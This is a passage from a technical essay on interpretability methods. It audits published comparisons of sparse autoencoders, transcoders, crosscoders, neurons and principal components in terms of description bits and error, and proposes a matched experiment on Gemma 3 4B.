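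Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders on cosine similarity. They matched the size of the changes better one layer after the intervention, but the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders grew slightly faster after that. If cross-layer transcoders regularly skipped important steps, we might expect them to do clearly worse on this test. But the test averages over many features, so it could miss the loss of a particular step like the one in the licence example.

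Another proposed remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder blocks from 3,240 to about 400. It would also prevent features from skipping over long stretches of the network, though they could still skip steps within the window. Some of the benefit of sharing may be lost, as it was with narrower windows in the earlier experiments on windowed crosscoders.

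## Which of these comparisons are fair at equal cost?

A comparison is fair if each kind of unit uses the same number of bits to describe the same thing and is judged by the same measure of accuracy. Few published comparisons meet this standard, because researchers usually match only the number of active units. All the bit figures below come from the simple formula, not from the studies, and allow 7 bits for each magnitude plus 1 for the sign where a value can be negative.

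### What has to be equal

Competing descriptions should cover the same site in the network and predict the same thing there. An SAE on the residual stream describes everything earlier layers wrote to it, while a neuron belongs to one MLP block, so a difference in their results may be due to the site as much as the unit. Methods can also predict the same vector from different inputs. In the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the SAE and the transcoder both had to produce the MLP output from 160-bit codes, but only the SAE received that output as its input. Researchers therefore need to state what each encoder takes as input and what the receiver already has.

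Active counts can't replace bits when dictionaries differ in size or when one unit contributes to several parts of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their weight components with transcoders, replacing all four MLP blocks of a small language model at once. They found no straightforward way to match the counts, so they tried several, including the number of active units per module and a count adjusted for how each method is built. The adjustment was needed because a cross-layer transcoder feature contributes to several blocks, while their own method splits two weight matrices in each block. If $k$ units are active in every module, the adjusted count per block is $2k$ for the weight components and averages $2.5k$ for the cross-layer transcoder, whose four blocks use $k$, $2k$, $3k$ and $4k$ features. A message would need to encode each of those features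 only once, so the adjusted count penalises the cross-layer transcoder more than bits would. The weight components had the better trade-off, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in training objectives arguably makes the comparison somewhat unfair to transcoders.

A fair comparison has to count the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself in the same way for every method. Mencattini and colleagues leave these bits out, which understates how many bits wide learned dictionaries need on short texts.

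The accuracy measure has to be the same too, and preferably there should be two, since reconstruction error and behavioural error can rank units differently. A single measure can also hide a large gap. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the first principal component, and a method rebuilds that component almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error outside the first component} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1 - w_1} .$$

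*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* puts the ratio at about 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods with total errors of 0.04% and 0.05% would look equally good in that model, although their errors in the remaining directions would be about 36% and 45%.

How a comparison treats sign matters most for neurons and principal components. Ye and colleagues chose the top ten neurons by absolute value but counted a neuron as active only when its activation was positive. Strong activations in gated models are negative about half the time, so around half of the ten places could go to activations that play no part in the neurons' explanations. Forcing every value to be positive doesn't work for units that need both signs. For example, Fel and colleagues avoid ReLU in their block dictionaries because it would restrict each block to a cone instead of a full subspace.

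Tuning effort is hard to measure, but a researcher can at least give every method the same extras, such as a trained correction or a loss function that matches the test. These can improve a method's results for reasons unrelated to its units. The explainer and the mix of strong and weak activations must also be the same for every method. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and score explanations, while Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, so their scores shouldn't be compared directly.

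### An audit of the published comparisons

The last column of the table shows which unit benefits from whatever the researchers left unequal, which is not necessarily the unit that won the comparison.

| Comparison | Matched | Not matched | Mismatch favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and fixed PCA, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Site, target, 64 coefficients | Bits (1,291 for the SAE, 512 for PCA in Gemma 2 2B) | SAE |
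| SAE and adaptive PCA, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Site, target, bits to within about 5% | No behavioural error for PCA | Neither |
| SAE, PCA and ICA, Cunningham and colleagues | Site, explainer, active count in one check | Reconstruction error, amount of training data for ICA | SAE over ICA |
| SAE and top 32 neurons, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | Explainer, approximate bits | Reconstruction error | Unclear |
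| SAE and top 10 neurons, Ye and colleagues | MLP block, benchmark, explainer | Bits (about 2,100 and 212) | SAE on accuracy, neurons on legibility |
| SAE and all neurons, Ye and colleagues | MLP block, benchmark, explainer | Bits (about 2,100 and 73,728) | Neurons on accuracy, SAE on legibility |
| SAE and output coordinates, Marks and colleagues | Model, task, attribution method | Error nodes, choice of coordinates | SAE |
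| SAE and neurons, Arora and colleagues | Model, task, attribution method, bits per ordinary node | Error nodes | SAE |
| Trained and partly frozen SAEs, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Site, target, width, active count | Bits for the dictionary | Trained SAE, slightly |
| SAE and plain transcoder, Paulo and colleagues | Target, width, active count, training text, explainer | Vector that the encoder reads | SAE on accuracy, perhaps transcoder on legibility |
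| SAE and skip transcoder, Paulo and colleagues | Target, width, active count, training text, explainer | Vector that the encoder reads, skip path | Skip transcoder on accuracy |
| SAE and plain transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues | Target, active count | Tuning of the learning rate | Transcoder |
| SAE and transcoder in a sparse model, Korznikov and colleagues | Target, width, active count | Encoder's resemblance to the block | Transcoder |
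| Neurons and transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski | Site, target, test text | Bits, trained correction for neurons only | Neurons on behavioural error |
| Crosscoder and separate SAEs, Lindsey and colleagues | Layers, total active count | Dictionary size | Unclear |
| Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues | Number of features | Decoder weights (nine times as many) | Cross-layer transcoder |
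| Transcoders and thresholded neurons, Ameisen and colleagues | Model, tests | Training to make up for dropped units | Transcoders |

A mismatch doesn't always weaken a result. The neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits did about as well as SAE features even though only the SAE circuits could include error nodes, so a more closely matched test would probably have helped the neurons. The skip transcoder's lower loss is more doubtful because the skip path, which was unmatched, produced the gain.

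The comparisons with adaptive PCA, partly frozen SAEs and plain transcoders come closest to using the same number of bits, the same target and the same test. None of them includes neurons, and the best-controlled tests of neurons match either the bits or the accuracy but not both.

### Neurons at equal bits

The SAE that Ye and colleagues used takes about ten times as many bits as the top ten neurons, so comparing the two can't show which unit has the better curve of error against bits. About 99 neurons would match the SAE's bits. The transcoder for the same layer has 89 active features and takes about 1,870 bits, slightly fewer than the SAE.

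The mismatch is smaller in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on Gemma 3 4B, where 64 signed neurons take 1,365 bits and 64 transcoder features take 1,600, equivalent to 75 neurons. However, one of Google's transcoders for the model averages only 47 active features, or 1,175 bits, equivalent to 55 neurons. Comparing that transcoder with 64 neurons gives the neurons more bits.

The bits needed to describe the dictionary can outweigh these differences. The neurons' decoder adds none, but at 16 bits per weight the transcoder's decoder adds roughly 1,070 bits per token when spread over 10 million tokens, and roughly 11 when spread over a billion.

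Shabalin and Piotrowski's linear correction adds only about 10 bits per token for its weights, because it acts on the pruned output, which the receiver can rebuild from the code. Its training is a bigger problem, because they included the test's own measure in the training loss and fitted the correction on about 164 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, which they also used for testing. They trained their own transcoders on a different collection. Fitting the same kind of map to the transcoders' output would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the correction.

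### Does a skip path cost anything?

With 32 active features, Paulo and colleagues' SAE, plain transcoder and skip transcoder for Pythia-160M each produce a 704-bit code. But the skip transcoder also applies a linear map to the block's whole input, a vector of 768 numbers. If the receiver doesn't have this vector, sending it at 8 bits per number takes another 6,144 bits.

The argument for leaving the input out of the description cost comes from circuit tracing. A researcher who traces a whole network has already described the block's input using the features active in earlier layers. If an earlier feature writes along $d$ and a later one reads along $e$, the skip path links them with the fixed weight $e^{\top} W_{\text{skip}}\,d$, apart from normalisation. The path adds links to the circuit but no units that need a label. Describing its weights adds only about 1 bit per token when spread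 over 10 million tokens.

However, a receiver who has the exact input could run the transcoder's encoder and work out the code without any message. With the network's weights, the receiver could even run the MLP block and get the output exactly. The 704 bits are then still useful as a measure of how much a person has to read to follow what the block did, but they no longer measure what has to be sent.

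A description of a single block by itself must also include the block's input. The skip transcoder then takes 6,848 bits, enough for an SAE with 311 active features. Sending the block's output directly would take only 6,144 bits, since it is also a vector of 768 numbers, and would need no dictionary. A rougher copy of the input would take fewer bits. By the rate-distortion result used earlier for GPT-2, a copy with an error of 5% needs at most about 1,660 bits, but that is still more than twice the length of the transcoder's code.

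Treating the input as free is more sensible for circuit tracing, because the other reading makes the skip transcoder pointless by construction. But if the input is free for one method, it should be free for all of them. Although an SAE can't use a linear path from its own input, a researcher could fit a linear map from the block's input to the block's output and train the SAE on whatever the map fails to predict. At 704 bits, this SAE would be the fair comparison for the skip transcoder. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the skip path with a separately derived linear approximation of the block, which would be a first step.

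Limiting the rank of the skip path is a compromise. A path of rank $r$ passes only $r$ numbers, so it takes $8r$ bits when the input counts toward the description cost. A rank of 32 would add 256 bits to the 704. Plotting the error for several ranks would show how much of the benefit depends on the full path.

### How much is an error node worth?

Like Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues counted each error node in an SAE circuit as a single node. They included an error node if its attribution score was high enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, an error node is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 8 bits per value. An SAE feature in the same circuit takes about 27 bits, including the bits for its layer, so one error node takes as many bits as about 1,200 features. A circuit of 200 neurons takes only about 5,400 bits.

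Sending the node takes fewer bits if the receiver accepts a less exact copy, but still too many to treat the node as equivalent to a feature. Ye and colleagues tested an SAE from the same public collection on the middle layer's MLP output, which left 41% of the variance unexplained. Reducing that to 5% would take at most about 1.5 bits per coordinate with ideal coding, or roughly 6,200 bits in total, which is still more than the 200-neuron circuit takes.

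Node counts don't give a fair comparison here, because neurons given the same allowance could form a small, perfectly faithful circuit that explains nothing. Suppose a single node could hold all the neurons that a circuit leaves out of one block at one token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, so on a five-token prompt, 160 such nodes would keep every neuron in the network. That is fewer than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed.

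A fair test could fix the error nodes at their average values, as it does with everything else outside the circuit. This may penalize SAEs heavily if many small errors add up. The test could also leave the errors in place and report separately how much of the effect passes through them, as the replacement score does for attribution graphs. Either way, the same rule should apply to neurons left out of the circuit.

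### The missing experiment

Gemma 3 4B would be a good model for comparing all eight kinds of unit on one plot. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a public collection for the instruction-tuned version, includes SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, with several widths and active counts. However, the crosscoders rebuild the residual stream at four layers, while the cross-layer transcoders rebuild the MLP outputs of the whole model, so at least one of them would have to be retrained to make the sites match.

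The site could be four MLP blocks, and the target could be what each block adds to the residual stream. In Gemma 3, this is the output of the extra normalisation layer after each block. Single-layer methods would use four separate dictionaries, a crosscoder would use one, and a cross-layer transcoder would cover only these four blocks. The horizontal axis would be the total number of bits for all four blocks. The table shows what 1,600 bits per block, or 6,400 in total, would allow.

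| Unit | Dictionary | Bits per active unit | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder feature | 262,144 per block | 25 | 64 per block |
| Signed neuron | 20,480 per block | 21.3 | 75 per block |
| Random direction | 262,144 per block | 26 | 61 per block |
| Principal component, chosen for each token | 2,560 per block | 19.3 | 82 per block |
| Principal component, fixed set | 200 per block | 8 | 200 per block |
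| Skip transcoder feature, input free | 262,144 per block | 25 | 64 per block |
| Skip transcoder feature, with a paid path of rank 100 | 262,144 per block | 25 | 32 per block |
| Crosscoder feature | 262,144 shared | 25 | 256 shared |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | 262,144 per block | 25 | 256 in total |

Repeating this at budgets from about 400 to 6,400 bits per block would give each unit a curve instead of a single point. The simple formula is enough for planning, but the final plot should use measured code lengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried holding the error fixed and computing the entropy of the rounded activations on handwritten digits. The same procedure would give the code lengths for both kinds of error. A second set of curves could show the dictionary's bits for 10 million and 1 billion tokens.

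A fair comparison should report reconstruction error both in total and with the first principal component removed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3, the error outside this component was about 2.1 times the total error. The comparison should also measure behavioural error as the KL divergence in two tests, one replacing a single block and one replacing all four, because errors can build up from block to block.

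Every method would have the option of a linear correction fitted to its output and a linear path from the block's input. Both would use the same training text and the same loss for all units. Each learned dictionary would get the same number of tuning runs and at least three random seeds. The same search algorithm could also choose the code for all dictionaries with a fixed set of directions, including the random ones, which would separate the quality of the directions from the quality of the encoder.

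The legibility tests should compare all units at matched points on these curves, with one set at 1,600 bits per block and another at equal KL divergence, whatever the number of bits. Matching KL divergence would keep a unit from scoring better just because it omits the activations that are hardest to explain. The same model would explain every unit from equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, with the active ones drawn from the whole range of activation strengths. Positive and negative activations would get separate explanations.

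The result also depends on whether the researcher samples units uniformly, to represent the whole dictionary, or by how often they fire, to represent the units active on a typical token. The two samples can differ greatly for transcoders, whose neuron-like features fire far more often than the rest. Samples must also be large enough to detect small gaps. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, comparing 500 units of each kind gives a standard error of about 0.01 for the difference in mean scores, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.02 or 0.03.

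A smaller version would need little new training. For a single MLP block, Google's SAEs and transcoders could already be plotted alongside the model's own neurons, principal components and random directions. Only the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders would be left for later.
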